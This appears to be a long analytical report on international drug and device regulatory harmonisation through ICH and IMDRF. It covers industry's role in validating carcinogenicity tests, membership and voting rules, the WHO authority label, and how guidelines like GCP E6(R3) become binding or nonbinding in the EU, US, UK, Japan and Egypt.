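Abraham objected that six-month trials would miss serious adverse reactions that occur later. Regulators had seen research on year-long trials in which about a quarter of serious adverse reactions occurred after the sixth month, and about an eighth appeared for the first time then. Regulators might still learn of these late reactions after the drug went on sale.

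The dispute over cancer tests is the best documented. Companies used to give a new drug to rats and mice for 18 to 24 months, most of the animals' natural lives. Unlike quick laboratory tests, these studies could find drugs that cause cancer without directly damaging DNA. *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world of pharmaceutical carcinogenic* (Abraham and Ballinger, 2012) reports that regulators in North America, western Europe and Japan had had the same standards since the late 1970s. If so, ICH had no differences to harmonize, and it changed the guideline in order to require less testing.

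Companies and European regulators proposed dropping the mouse study because they thought tumours in mice revealed little about the risk to people. The FDA refused. It wanted results from more than one species, because a drug that causes cancer in several species is the most likely to threaten humans. In 1997 ICH compromised by letting companies replace the two-year mouse study with a six-month test in mice genetically engineered to develop tumours quickly. Nobody had yet validated these tests for screening drugs.

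Companies then took charge of the validation. About thirty of them provided the core funding for a US$35 million program in 55 laboratories, and all nine members of its steering committee came from industry. Abraham and Ballinger studied the program and its consequences using documents and 53 interviews with company scientists, regulators, academics and others.

The program tested 21 compounds, of which 15 do not cause cancer in people and six do. Company scientists worried mainly about false alarms that might keep a safe drug off the market, and this mix of compounds was better for measuring false alarms than for finding out how often the tests would miss a dangerous drug. A former senior FDA scientist told the researchers that regulators would have chosen different compounds but went along with industry's selection.

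The new tests gave correct results for every compound that was harmless in both rodents and people. But of 32 tests on the six human carcinogens, only 17 detected the carcinogen, while nine missed it and six were unclear. The American and European agencies accepted the program's favourable reading of these results, but a British expert committee concluded that none of the engineered mice could replace the long study.

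Problems appeared when companies began to use the tests. By the mid-2000s, the most popular version had been negative for all five drugs submitted with it to EMA and for 16 of 17 submitted to the FDA. Most of those 16 had tested positive both in rats and in laboratory tests for genetic damage. Regulators began to suspect that the mouse test was missing carcinogens, and recommended 25 animals of each sex in every dose group instead of 15. Abraham and Ballinger describe this as capture followed by a partial recovery, and judge that the FDA was less captured than EMA.

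Abraham and Ballinger make a strong case that industry shaped the validation, since an industry committee chose the compounds and regulators accepted the choice. They have less evidence that patients were harmed. The 53% detection rate comes from repeated tests of only six carcinogens, and it describes the mouse test alone, whereas ICH still required a long study in rats. A US government institute found that the two together performed better than the mouse test. Abraham and Ballinger do not identify any medicine that gave patients cancer as a result of the change. Such a medicine would be hard to find, because cancers can take decades to develop and have many other causes.

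It is also hard to know what regulators would have done if companies had not taken part. European regulators supported dropping the mouse study, while the FDA, in the same forum, resisted it. *Pharmaceuticals, the state and the global harmonisation process* (Abraham, 2004) argues that regulators had come to see protecting their industries' position in world markets as their main job. The FDA's acting commissioner, James Benson, gave that view some support in 1990, when he said the agency should harmonize its requirements so that American industries would not face "a competitive disadvantage". If Abraham is right, regulators might have relaxed some tests even in a forum without companies.

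### How regulators and companies replied

Fernand Sauer, who had headed the Commission's pharmaceuticals unit, replied to Abraham that ICH had reduced the tests only after wide consultation and scientific inquiry, and that Europe and Japan had always considered the shorter tests adequate. That is a reasonable defence of a compromise between different national rules, but a weaker one for the mouse study if all three regions already had the same standard.

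Other participants told Berman that the experts' first loyalty was to science. The experts worked alongside others in their field, and anyone could read and criticize the published guideline, so bending the evidence would put their reputations at risk. Some of the company scientists whom Abraham and Ballinger interviewed spoke more openly about commercial pressure. One executive said that the thought of a positive result in the new mouse tests "really terrifies much of the pharmaceutical industry", because companies had not yet learned how to explain such results to regulators.

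Another good argument for requiring fewer tests is that it would spare animals. A long study uses 50 animals of each sex in every dose group, and its results do not always help a regulator judge the risk to people. *EMA commentary on the ICH guideline for testing for carcinogenicity* (van der Laan, 2023), written by European regulators, cites both the extensive use of animals and the cost as reasons for ICH to review the old requirement.

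In August 2022 ICH went further and published an addendum that sometimes lets companies skip the two-year rat study as well, if other evidence already shows whether a drug is likely to cause cancer. RAPS's *ICH announces guideline calling for reducing* reports that the stated aims of the original 2012 plan included making drug development faster and cheaper and addressing ethical concerns. Abraham and Ballinger had described a widespread hope in industry that dropping the mouse study would be a step toward ending long rodent studies altogether, and the addendum moves in that direction. This time ICH ran a prospective study of the new approach before it changed the guideline, whereas in the 1990s it had approved the new mouse tests before anyone validated them.

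Regulators also point out that they have the final say, which ICH's anniversary publication credits to its current structure (ICH, 2021). But regulators alone also signed the disputed guidelines of the 1990s, after public consultation. A final vote lets them reject a text they believe is unsafe. It helps less when they rely on companies for the evidence they would need to judge that.

Berman finds it hard to judge whether the guidelines were biased toward industry. When a guideline shortens a test, the change could reflect commercial pressure, better science or a fair compromise between countries, and critics and defenders can often cite the same document. She argues that the appearance of a conflict of interest is itself a problem because it leads people to doubt the guidelines even when the science is sound.

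### Who had no seat

Some critics thought ICH's standards were too high. The WHO argued that ICH increasingly relied on advanced technology without showing that it made medicines safer, and that complying came at a significant cost. Large companies could afford this more easily than small manufacturers, especially those in developing countries.

Berman (2012), in *The Distributional Effects of Transnational Pharmaceutical Regulation*, reviewed research on the manufacturing and clinical practice guidelines. She found that both raised costs, which favored large exporters over smaller local companies and publicly funded bodies. The guidelines also generally improved the scientific and regulatory abilities of the companies and countries that adopted them.

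These findings are compatible with Abraham and Reed's. A large research company saves money when ICH drops an animal study, and it can also gain when ICH sets manufacturing standards that its smaller competitors struggle to afford.

Makers of generic medicines had particular reason to complain. ICH wrote its guidelines for new medicines, but regulators came to apply some of them, mostly those on quality, to generic copies. For years the generic industry could attend only as an "interested party", invited to working groups on relevant subjects. By October 2016 the international generic and self-medication associations were full members. Brennan (2017), in *ICH Offers Updates on New Members, Progress on Guidelines*, reported that the American biotechnology association BIO had joined them. Berman still considered the generic makers far from equal in 2017. In June 2018 the assembly elected their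 association and BIO to the management committee (ICH, 2018), where only the founding industry associations have permanent seats.

Patients' organizations had no seat in early ICH. People involved told Berman that these groups lacked the necessary scientific expertise, and she adds that they were less prominent in 1990. They could comment on drafts only after regulators and companies had agreed on the first version. The FDA had asked for safeguards such as openness and ethics rules, yet ICH had neither the balance of interests nor the appeals procedure that US policy calls for in standards bodies.

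Independent scientists also had only a small role. Some academics advised subcommittees of the mouse-test program, but its organizers did not consult the International Agency for Research on Cancer, the WHO body that classifies substances by whether they cause cancer in people. One of the program's leading supporters told Abraham and Ballinger that he considered the agency "political" and disagreed with some of its classifications.

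## Who may join and who votes

Three regulators founded ICH, and by June 2026 it had 19. Before joining, a regulator has to attend meetings, supply experts and put three guidelines into effect. All 19 have an equal vote on final guidelines, but the founders keep permanent seats on the committee that prepares most decisions.

### Classes of membership

The European Commission, the FDA and Japan's health ministry (which shares its membership with the medicines agency PMDA) are ICH's founding regulatory members. Health Canada and Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator, are standing regulatory members. Both moved from observer to full member in 2014, according to RAPS's *ICH looks to global expansion*. Every regulator that joined later is an ordinary regulatory member.

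| Class | Who belongs (June 2026) | Vote on final guidelines | Management committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding regulatory members | 3 | Yes | Permanent seats |
| Standing regulatory members | 2 | Yes | Permanent seats |
| Other regulatory members | 14 | Yes | Seats by election |
| Industry members | 6 associations | No | Permanent seats for the 3 founders, others by election |
| Standing observers | WHO and IFPMA | No | Attend without a vote |
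| Other observers | 41 | No | None |

The European Commission has one vote for the whole European Union, and Singapore's regulator has one vote for a single city. Britain therefore lost its place when it left the EU. *MHRA (UK) now also a full ICH Member* reports that the UK regulator, the MHRA, belonged to both ICH and the IMDRF as part of the EU system, became an observer after Brexit, and then joined both in its own right.

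Becoming an observer is much easier than becoming a member. An ICH speaker quoted by RAPS called the criteria "quite basic". Observers include individual regulators, regional groups such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and international organizations. They may attend the assembly, and ICH places no duties on them. The two standing observers have more access. IFPMA, one of the two, may send up to two delegates to both the assembly and the management committee, and may appoint one expert and one alternate to each working group (IFPMA, 2024).

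### What a regulator must do before it joins

Lindström-Gommers set out the admission test in 2016, a year after the reform that created the assembly. A regulator must have:

- attended at least three ICH meetings in the previous two years;
- appointed experts to a certain number of working groups;
- implemented three guidelines: Q1 on stability testing, Q7 on the manufacture of active ingredients, and E6 on good clinical practice.

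The assembly then decides whether to admit it. The three guidelines were still a condition for admission when Nigeria joined in November 2025, according to SBE News (2025), a Nigerian outlet.

ICH has good reason to ask for this record in advance, because it cannot legally enforce a promise to adopt guidelines later. A regulator that has already changed its rules on three subjects has shown that it has the legal power, staff and enough political support to do so. The choice of guidelines also matters because each requires a different capacity: reviewers who can judge shelf-life data for Q1, inspectors who understand chemical plants for Q7, and some oversight of hospitals and trial sponsors for E6.

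An agency's record of attending meetings and supplying experts shows whether it will share the work. ICH decides by consensus, so a member that stayed away during the drafting and objected at the end could delay everyone else.

A regulator needs a record of appointing experts to join ICH, but ordinary observers have no automatic right to appoint them. ICH has to let an applicant into its working groups first, which gives existing members some control over how soon it qualifies. The membership test also favors agencies that can afford to send specialists abroad twice a year. The third condition is better evidence of intent than of competence, because a regulator can adopt a guideline without having the inspectors to enforce it.

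New members must keep implementing guidelines after admission. ICH sorts its guidelines into three tiers by importance, and Tier 1 consists of the three in the admission test. Tier 2 has five more, which cover the reporting of side effects, a shared medical dictionary and the Common Technical Document. New members have about five years to implement these, and should implement the remaining guidelines, Tier 3, as soon as they can. RAPS's *ICH survey shows uptick in guideline implementation* reports that regulators' implementation of the Tier 2 guidelines rose from 47% in 2019 to 73% in 2024 in ICH's surveys. The 2024 figure includes some observers, who were not obliged to implement any guidelines.

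South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA (2025), acknowledged the duty when it announced its admission to ICH, writing that success "relies heavily on regulators' commitment" to put final guidelines into their national systems. ICH staggers the work, so a regulator can join before it is able to apply every guideline, and can vote on new guidelines while it catches up on the old ones. The drawback is that for some years a member may help write rules more advanced than the ones it applies at home.

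### From 8 members to 25

ICH's eight members at the time of its 2015 reform were five regulators and three industry associations, according to Pink Sheet's *ICH Reformed At Last, Expects More Drug Regulators To Join In*. ICH said in a press release that the reform would make it a truly global initiative (reposted by the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy as *ICH announces organisational changes as it marks 25 years of successful harmonisation*, 2015).

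ICH admitted 14 observers in mid-2016, according to RAPS's *ICH adds 14 new observers, adopts new guidelines*. Some became members within months, and others are still waiting for membership.

| Date | Members | Observers | Regulators that joined since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 8 | 2 | |
| October 2016 | 10 | 20 | None (two industry associations joined) |
| June 2018 | 16 | 27 | South Korea, Brazil, China, Singapore, Taiwan |
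| Mid-2020 | 17 | 32 | Turkey |
| November 2021 | 19 | 35 | Saudi Arabia, Mexico |
| June 2024 | 23 | 35 | United Kingdom, Egypt, Argentina, Jordan |
| November 2025 | 25 | 41 | Nigeria, South Africa |
| June 2026 | 25 | 43 | None |

Counting only observers underestimates interest in ICH, because regulators leave the observer list when they become members. ICH added two observers in June 2026, the regulators of Pakistan and New Zealand, according to Swissmedic.

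Brazil joined in November 2016 and China in June 2017, later than a headline in the trade newsletter Pharma Japan had suggested. In May 2015 it said that ICH would probably accept both as assembly members at its next meeting. Egypt's agency became the first African member, bringing the total to 21, according to Citeline's *Egyptian Agency Becomes First ICH Member From Africa, Get Rights To USP*. Nigeria and South Africa followed together in November 2025.

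India and Russia became observers in 2016, and a decade later neither had become a member. India's absence matters more for medicines because its factories supply generic drugs and active ingredients to much of the world. Indian manufacturers that export to ICH countries have to satisfy regulators who apply Q7, a guideline that India's own regulator has no vote to change.

ICH meets twice a year, so a regulator with no attendance record could in principle meet the attendance condition in little more than a year. South Korea went from observer to member within months in 2016, probably because it had taken part in ICH's work before the reform. Turkey, an observer from 2018, became a member in 2020, according to RAPS's *ICH updates on upcoming guidelines, adds new participants*. Mexico took five years and South Africa nine, with Mexico becoming a member at the November 2021 assembly described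 in Swissmedic's *ICH and IPRP meetings*.

Hong Kong became an observer in October 2023 and wants full membership as part of a plan to approve medicines itself instead of relying on other regulators' decisions. Its government said full membership could take up to ten years, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong joins global drug regulator body*.

### How the regulators decide

If the assembly cannot reach consensus, it votes, and each member has one vote. Only regulators vote on final guidelines. In October 2015, the three founding regulators held three of the five regulatory votes, a majority. By June 2026, they held three of 19. Even if Canada and Switzerland voted with them, the five oldest regulatory members would have well under half the regulatory votes.

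But votes are rare, and the management committee shapes what reaches the assembly. It ranks proposed topics and recommends whether to adopt, amend or withdraw a guideline. Eight of its members have permanent seats.

The reform allowed the assembly to elect up to six more members to the ICH Management Committee, four of which could be regulators, by 1 January 2018. The assembly held the election in June 2018, about five months late. RAPS's *ICH advances guidance, adds new members* reports that China, Singapore and South Korea won seats. Citeline's *Brazilian Regulator Wins Place On ICH Management Committee* reports that Brazil's regulator, ANVISA, won a seat in November 2019 and said it would have more say in setting guidelines. The Saudi regulator, SFDA, later became the first from the Middle East to sit on the committee.

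If the assembly fills all six elected seats, the committee has nine regulators, five of whom never have to stand for election. Industry then holds five of the committee's 14 seats, a larger share than its six of 25 in the assembly.

The older members have also held the top posts. In 2016 only the permanent regulatory members could choose the management committee's chair. Any regulatory member can stand for chair or vice-chair of the assembly, but the Commission and Japan held those posts in 2016, the Commission and Swissmedic in 2021 and 2024, and Swissmedic and Health Canada in 2026. All of these are among the original five regulators. Newer members may have had too little time to build up experience, though by 2026 the reform was ten years old.

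### How the device forum admits regulators

The IMDRF has no assembly, so a regulator outside its management committee has no say in the final text. In 2024 the committee had 11 members: Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, Russia, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

| Class | What it may do | Who belonged in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Management committee | Decides on membership, topics and final documents | The 11 regulators named above |
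| Official observers | Attend committee meetings and join working groups, without taking part in decisions | Argentina, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and the WHO |
| Affiliate members | Attend open sessions and join some working groups | Regulators including those of Chile, Cuba, India, Israel and South Africa |

Regional groups of regulators also take part, which gives smaller countries an indirect route into the discussions.

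A regulator that wants a seat on the committee normally serves as an official observer first. It must show that it contributes to working groups and has a working system of device regulation based largely on GHTF and IMDRF documents. The committee must then agree to admit it. The requirements for affiliates are lighter, and they need to use only some of the documents. Like ICH, the IMDRF considers what a regulator has already done, but it relies more on the committee's judgment and less on a fixed list of guidelines.

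The two forums have different memberships. Russia has helped to run the IMDRF but has remained an observer at ICH. Switzerland has a permanent seat on ICH's management committee but in 2024 was only an observer at the IMDRF. ICH has given full votes to many more regulators, including, since 2022, those of Egypt, Jordan, Nigeria and South Africa. Most newcomers to the IMDRF have become affiliates. A small committee can reach consensus more easily, but affiliates have less reason to feel that the documents are theirs.

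### The WHO label that came with membership

The WHO used to give ICH's member regulators a valuable title, "stringent regulatory authority", which it defined mainly by an agency's connection with ICH. The title also covered ICH's observers, Canada and Switzerland, and a few agencies, such as Australia's, that had legally binding recognition agreements with a member.

The label mattered most to countries with small regulators and to organizations that buy medicines for them. The Global Fund, which pays for treatment of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, could accept a medicine because a stringent authority had approved it. The WHO and national agencies could use that authority's review instead of repeating all the work. Approval by a labelled regulator could therefore help a company sell its medicine in other countries.

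This shortcut was reasonable while ICH had only a few members, all with large, experienced agencies. It made less sense after 2015, when a regulator could join once it had implemented three guidelines. None of the three measures how well an agency reviews a complete application, or how quickly it acts when a medicine on sale turns out to be dangerous. Citeline's *ICH Expansion Prompts WHO To Review Definition Of 'Stringent Regulatory Authorities'* reports that the changes at ICH led the WHO to propose a new definition, and that EFPIA thought a review made sense.

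The WHO first froze the list, counting only connections with ICH from before 23 October 2015. That stopped the label from spreading automatically, but it also shut out capable regulators that joined later. In 2022 the WHO replaced the label with "WHO-listed authority". The WHO now assesses each agency directly, using a common set of indicators and a check of its performance in practice, and can list it for particular functions and products. The agencies of South Korea, Singapore and Switzerland were the first to qualify, in October 2023. Under the frozen definition, South Korea and Singapore could not have qualified through ICH.

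The label cannot explain most of ICH's growth, because regulators kept applying after the reform, when new members no longer received it. ANVISA's comment suggests that one motive was to have a louder voice, and Brazil's drug industry welcomed the agency's election to the management committee. A government may also hope that companies will bring new medicines and clinical trials to a country whose rules they already know.

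### Whether the founders still set the rules

The oldest complaint about ICH's membership is that a few rich countries wrote rules that everyone else had to accept. Some of the founders' supporters worried instead that opening ICH up would weaken the founders' leadership. In November 2014, as ICH prepared its reform, Pharma Japan asked in a headline whether a more open ICH could maintain "tri-polar" leadership by Europe, the United States and Japan.

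The admission test partly supports the complaint. The six founding parties ran ICH when it wrote the original versions of all three guidelines, so Brazil, China and Nigeria had to adopt guidelines they had no vote on before they could vote on new ones. ICH also expects new members to implement the rest of its guidelines, with the heavier costs for small local manufacturers that Berman described. Lindström-Gommers counted more than 60 guidelines by October 2016, before any regulator from outside the original five had become a member.

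ICH took 24 years to admit a regulator from outside the founding three as a full member. Its defenders can answer that it opened in stages, first to observers, then to Canada and Switzerland as full members, then to other regulators from 2016, some of which got committee seats from 2018. Caution alone hardly explains the delay, though it had practical advantages, since consensus among dozens of agencies with very different resources might have been impossible in 1990. The founders also had most of the experience with new medicines and did most of the early work.

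Newer members, from Brazil to Saudi Arabia, have begun to change the guidelines they inherited. Their regulators had a vote on the recent rewrites of the good clinical practice and stability guidelines, two of the three texts in the admission test. The founders' permanent committee seats are harder to defend. They made sense to keep ICH stable during the reform, but 14 of its 19 regulators now have to compete for a few elected seats while the other five do not.

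Removing the permanent seats would probably change less than critics hope. If the FDA refused to implement a guideline, companies would still need separate studies for the world's largest medicines market, so the guideline would be of limited use to them. Other regulators would have strong reasons to take the FDA's objections seriously even if it had no special status in ICH.

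## How a nonbinding guideline enters national practice

After ICH adopts a final guideline, each regulator still has to put it into effect at home, in Step 5. Adoption alone gives companies no new duties. According to McBride, in *International Harmonization via ICH, WHO, and Other Global Initiatives*, regulators use the same procedures for this step as for their other guidelines and requirements. These procedures and the legal force of the result differ from country to country.

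Regulators also set their own dates for implementing guidelines. ICH adopted Q12, its guideline on changes after approval, in 2019. Health Canada's *International Council for Harmonisation (ICH)* gives December 2025, six years later, as the target for interim implementation. Anyone can look up such delays. According to GMP Publishing's *GMP topical*, ICH published a searchable table in November 2019 showing whether and when each member had implemented each guideline, with the national reference number.

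### The United States: guidance that binds nobody

An ICH guideline becomes an FDA guidance document when the FDA publishes it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Good guidance practices* (2019), guidance describes the agency's current thinking and legally binds neither the public nor the FDA. A company may take a different approach if it complies with the relevant statutes and regulations, and the FDA will discuss that approach with the company.

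Although FDA guidance is nonbinding, the agency's regulation lets employees depart from it only with "appropriate justification and supervisory concurrence". *Comment from Public Member Erika Lietzan* (2020), addressed to a federal body that studies how agencies work, called the staff "somewhat bound". In Lietzan's experience, FDA lawyers use the rule to force a review of decisions that deviate from guidance, and staff take it seriously. This is one person's account, but it fits the regulation's wording.

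The regulation also requires the FDA to state prominently that a guidance document is nonbinding, and it bars the agency from writing "must" or "shall" except to describe a legal requirement. The FDA may leave such words in an ICH draft, because the draft comes from international negotiations, but it has to remove them from the final American version. If an official treats guidance as binding anyway, a company can complain to the official's supervisor and then to an ombudsman.

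A company that departs from an ICH guideline in the United States risks delay and expense more than punishment. The guideline is not binding, but regulations on informed consent, ethics review and drug applications are, and reviewers may decide that the company's alternative does not meet them. By then the company may have finished its trial and have to pay for another. FDA's *Background* puts this more mildly, describing guidance as offering approaches that may help companies reach their regulatory goals.

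### The European Union: deviations need a justification

EMA's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP) implements each final ICH guideline as a European guideline. EMA's glossary entry *Guideline* describes such documents as not legally binding but adds that applicants need to justify any deviation. According to EMA's *Quality guidelines*, a company has to justify the deviation fully when it submits its application, and should discuss its plans with the agency beforehand through scientific advice, a service for companies still developing a medicine.

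European law gives the guidelines weight without making them binding. The annex to the EU's main medicines directive, passed in 2001, requires applicants to take the committee's scientific guidelines into account. The guidelines are meant to help the member states and the agency interpret and apply the detailed legal requirements in the same way, according to an EU text quoted in Applied Clinical Trials' *EU Guidance on Guidance*. The EU's 2014 Clinical Trials Regulation names ICH and requires investigators and sponsors (the companies or institutions responsible for trials) to take appropriate account of its guidelines on good clinical practice.

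EU law also requires the trial data in an approval application to comply with good clinical practice (Twomey 2025, *Overview of ICH E6 R3 renovation*), and the ICH guideline is the accepted description of that practice. A sponsor could try to show that it met the legal standard another way, but it would have to convince inspectors trained on the ICH text. If it failed, it might be unable to use its data.

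### Japan: notices and ordinances

Japan's health ministry usually puts ICH guidelines into effect by sending notices to prefectural health departments, which pass them on to the companies and hospitals in their areas. In December 2022, for example, it sent out E8(R1), the revised guideline on clinical studies in general, 14 months after ICH adopted it (Japan's health ministry, 2022). A company that departs from a notice has to explain why to the officials reviewing its application, much as it would if it departed from a European guideline.

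Good clinical practice has a stronger legal form in Japan. The country's first standard, introduced in 1989, was not binding and "caused many problems", according to Suzuki's (2025) review of good clinical practice. After ICH agreed on a guideline in 1996, the health ministry wrote its content into a legally binding ordinance, issued in March 1997. The ordinance sets the standard for trials whose results a company will submit for approval, and separate guidance helps companies and hospitals comply, according to a health ministry notice (2021). PMDA, the medicines agency, checks whether the trials in an application complied, and a company that breaks the ordinance risks having its data rejected.

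The ministry does not amend the ordinance every time ICH revises the guideline. In 2016, ICH added material on managing quality and on monitoring trials according to risk. PMDA's *E6(R3) (Step 4)*, which lists the Japanese documents for each version, shows that Japan implemented these additions in July 2019 by revising its guidance and issuing three further documents.

### Egypt: the whole quality series at once

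Egypt adopted ICH's entire quality series in a single notice. The Egyptian Drug Authority's *Adoption of The International Council for Harmonizations (ICH); Quality Guidelines* (2026) makes Q1 to Q14 "binding technical references" for developing, making and controlling medicines. The notice took effect when it was issued in May 2026 and replaced one from February 2025. It covers manufacturers and authorization holders that operate in Egypt or supply its market, which should apply the guidelines in proportion to the type of product, the complexity of the process and the risk to patients.

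Wholesale adoption saves a regulator from writing its own standards on dozens of technical subjects, but it also lets the regulator adopt texts without examining each one. The Egyptian notice shows signs of haste. It lists the April 2025 draft of the new stability guideline alongside the older guidelines that the draft was meant to replace. It also lists a draft on substances that leach out of packaging. The notice is labeled version 3/0 on the cover and version 2/0 in the text. The agency may have listed the drafts only as background, but a manufacturer would have trouble telling which stability guideline was binding in May 2026. ICH has since published the final version, and the agency promises to keep up with revisions.

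The Egyptian agency's department for inspecting medicine factories issued the notice, so a manufacturer that departs from a guideline can expect questions at its next inspection. The manufacturer also has less room than an American company to argue that another method is just as good, because the FDA invites alternatives, while the Egyptian agency offers only proportionality in how guidelines are applied.

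### One guideline in four jurisdictions

The latest version of the good clinical practice guideline, E6(R3), shows how much these routes can differ. Twomey, EMA's head of inspections, who chaired the working group for the regulators, lists the complaints that led to it. Trials had changed faster than the guideline, and many people thought the old version treated every trial alike. Academic researchers in particular objected to heavy procedures in low-risk studies. The new version asks sponsors to identify in advance which parts of a trial matter most for participants' safety and for reliable results, and to concentrate their checks on those.

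ICH divided the guideline into a set of principles and two annexes. On 6 January 2025, ICH's regulatory members adopted the principles and Annex 1, which explains how to apply them in ordinary trials.

| Jurisdiction | In effect | Legal form | Local changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 23 July 2025 | European guideline, supported by laws that require good clinical practice | None of substance |
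| United States | Published 9 September 2025, with no later date of effect | Nonbinding FDA guidance | A statement that the text binds nobody |
| United Kingdom | 28 April 2026 | Principles are law; sponsors must have regard to the annexes | Three additional British principles |
| Japan | Expected by March 2027 | Ministerial ordinance, guidance and notices | Text fitted to Japanese rules, with other reforms of trials |

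The EU dates come from EMA's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the FDA repeats that a sponsor may use an alternative approach if it satisfies the law. The FDA also classified the guidance as "deregulatory" under a 2025 executive order, presumably because it lets sponsors do less checking in low-risk trials. Health Canada had its own target date of 1 April 2026 for E6(R3).

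Britain went furthest in turning the text into law. Its amended regulations require anyone who conducts or sponsors a trial to follow the conditions and principles of good clinical practice. These include those in the ICH guideline "as amended from time to time", plus two British principles on insurance and compliance with the Declaration of Helsinki, an ethical code for medical research. MHRA's *Clinical trials for medicines* explains that this duty covers the guideline's principles, not the whole guideline. But the regulations also require sponsors and investigators to have regard to all relevant guidance, so they cannot ignore the annexes.

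The phrase "as amended from time to time" means that if ICH changes the principles, the legal duty in Britain changes too, without a new vote in Parliament. The government laid the regulations before Parliament on 12 December 2024, more than three weeks before ICH adopted the version that sponsors now have to follow. Britain's regulator has one of ICH's 19 regulatory votes, so other countries' regulators could in principle outvote it on wording that has legal force in Britain. Parliament could repeal the reference, and the principles are broad enough that a sudden change is unlikely. But a country keeps more control if it copies a guideline into its own law than if it refers to whichever version is current.

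Japan copies the text instead, and adjusts it. In PMDA (2026), a set of slides from a June briefing, officials said that they expected to amend the ordinance during the fiscal year that ends in March 2027. They plan to keep its main structure while adding a chapter of basic principles and another on the quality of trial data. They are also using the occasion to change several Japanese practices:

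- Hospital directors now choose the ethics board that reviews a trial, so a trial at twenty hospitals may go before many boards. Sponsors would be able to apply directly to a single board. The ministry wants one board to review at least 80% of new multi-hospital trials within eight years of the change.
- Sponsors would gain the right to check on the companies that hospitals hire to help run trials.
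- Japan requires sponsors to forward every individual report of certain side effects abroad. They would instead select the important ones.

Japan's move to single ethics review comes only partly from ICH. E6(R3) helped Japanese officials argue for the change by making clear that a sponsor may submit a trial to an ethics board, but they had been discussing single review for more than ten years. An international guideline can help officials justify a reform they already wanted.

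PMDA acknowledges that an ordinance alone can do little. Japan formally adopted the 2016 guidance on risk-based monitoring, but the agency says the approach has not spread, and it expects the same to happen with E6(R3) unless habits change. It asked hospitals about 54 complaints of excessive work in trials and found that 37 arose at 40% or more of them. Six of the 37 occurred only in Japan, and another 16 occurred abroad in a milder form. PMDA concluded that most of these problems came from custom and poor communication, not from the rules.

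The two jurisdictions that adopted E6(R3) as guidance took between six and eight months. Of the two using binding forms, Britain took almost 16 months, and Japan will need more than two years if it uses the whole fiscal year. One would expect binding forms to take longer, because a regulator can issue guidance on its own authority, while new law has to pass through ministries or a parliament. But four cases cannot prove that they do, especially since Britain and Japan combined the guideline with wider reforms.

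### Annex 2

ICH adopted Annex 2 on 3 June 2026. It covers trials that people join from home or at a local clinic, trials built into ordinary medical care, and trials that use data such as health records and insurance claims. Eglovitch (2026), in *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*, found no major changes from the November 2024 draft. The additions include a statement that participants can give informed consent by video call.

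The annex leaves some important questions to national law. For instance, a sponsor may send a trial medicine directly to a participant's home only where local rules permit it. When a sponsor relies on hospital records to show that a medicine works, the annex calls for access to the original records so that someone can check them. If the hospital or insurer that owns the records refuses, the sponsor should consult the regulator. These provisions make it easier for countries with different privacy and pharmacy laws to accept one text, but a sponsor planning the same home-based trial in several countries still has to check each country's rules.

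Regulators are again implementing the guidance at different speeds. The CHMP adopted the annex 22 days after ICH did, and it takes effect in the EU on 15 January 2027. In Britain, sponsors must have regard to it as guidance. Japan had not finished implementing the earlier parts when ICH adopted the annex. The FDA had released its own version of the draft for public comment, and it reopened the comment period in March 2025 (FDA notice, *E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice*, 2025).

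### Device guidance that needed new laws

The GHTF set itself a harder task. ICH mostly told regulators what evidence to look for within approval systems that they already had. The GHTF described how the system itself should work. Its regulatory model had three main components:

- essential principles, which are general requirements for safety and performance that every device should meet;
- four risk classes, from A for simple items such as tongue depressors to D for devices such as heart valves;
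- checks on the manufacturer and its evidence that become stricter as the risk rises.

A regulator cannot adopt most of this by publishing guidance. If a statute sorts devices into three classes, officials cannot create a fourth until a legislature or a minister changes the law.

| Jurisdiction | What happened to the GHTF's ideas |
|---|---|
| Australia | Put essential principles into new device regulations in 2002 |
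| Japan | Introduced four risk classes by an amendment passed in 2002 and in force from 2005 |
| Singapore | Adopted classes A to D in its 2010 regulations |
| India | Adopted classes A to D in its 2017 rules |
| European Union | Already had similar rules; its 2017 regulation cites GHTF and IMDRF guidance |
| United States | Kept the three classes that Congress created in 1976 |
| China | Kept three classes |

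The GHTF had the most success where governments were already about to write new device laws. Singapore and India had regulated few devices before and could start from its model. Europe had little to change, because its 1993 directive already contained essential requirements and four risk classes, and the GHTF's documents drew heavily on European practice. The preamble to the EU's 2017 regulation states that guidance from the GHTF and its successor, the IMDRF, should be taken into account in areas such as classification.

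The model made little progress in the United States. Under the 1976 law, many companies can sell a new device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, a test that has no counterpart in the GHTF's model. FDA officials had helped lead the GHTF, but they could not rewrite an act of Congress. American manufacturers had also built their businesses around the existing law and had no strong reason to ask for a new one.

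### How the IMDRF avoided the problem

The IMDRF's founders learned from this. When the new forum took over, Medtech Insight's *With Transition To IMDRF, Focus Shifts To Convergence On Discrete Regulatory Practices* reported that its working groups would take up practical issues "that will not require country-level legislative changes to implement". A common table of contents for applications meets that condition, since a regulator can usually decide for itself how it wants a file arranged. The ten principles on machine learning also meet it.

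Unique device identifiers are a more doubtful case. These codes on a device's label identify the model and the batch or serial number, so that a hospital can find a faulty implant quickly. Regulators can agree on how the codes should work even if they put the same implant in different risk classes. The IMDRF published its guidance on the codes in December 2013.

But a binding rule is still needed to make manufacturers print the codes. In the United States, Congress ordered the FDA in 2007 to set up such a system, and the agency issued a binding rule in September 2013, three months before the IMDRF finished its document. The EU required the codes in its 2017 regulation. The FDA could act under its existing powers only because Congress had already granted them, and Europe needed new legislation. "No new law" was therefore only a rough guide to choosing topics.

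This approach lets regulators act on most of what they agree on, but it leaves the largest differences between countries unchanged. A manufacturer can now send similar files to several regulators, yet one may want a clinical trial while another accepts a comparison with an older device.

### Why a voluntary text becomes hard to ignore

A guideline affects how companies plan their trials because the agency that adopts it will also judge their products. A company has to design and pay for a trial years before any reviewer sees the results. If it follows the guideline, a reviewer who objects has to argue against the agency's own published position. A company that departs from the guideline has to justify that choice to the reviewer after it has already spent the money.

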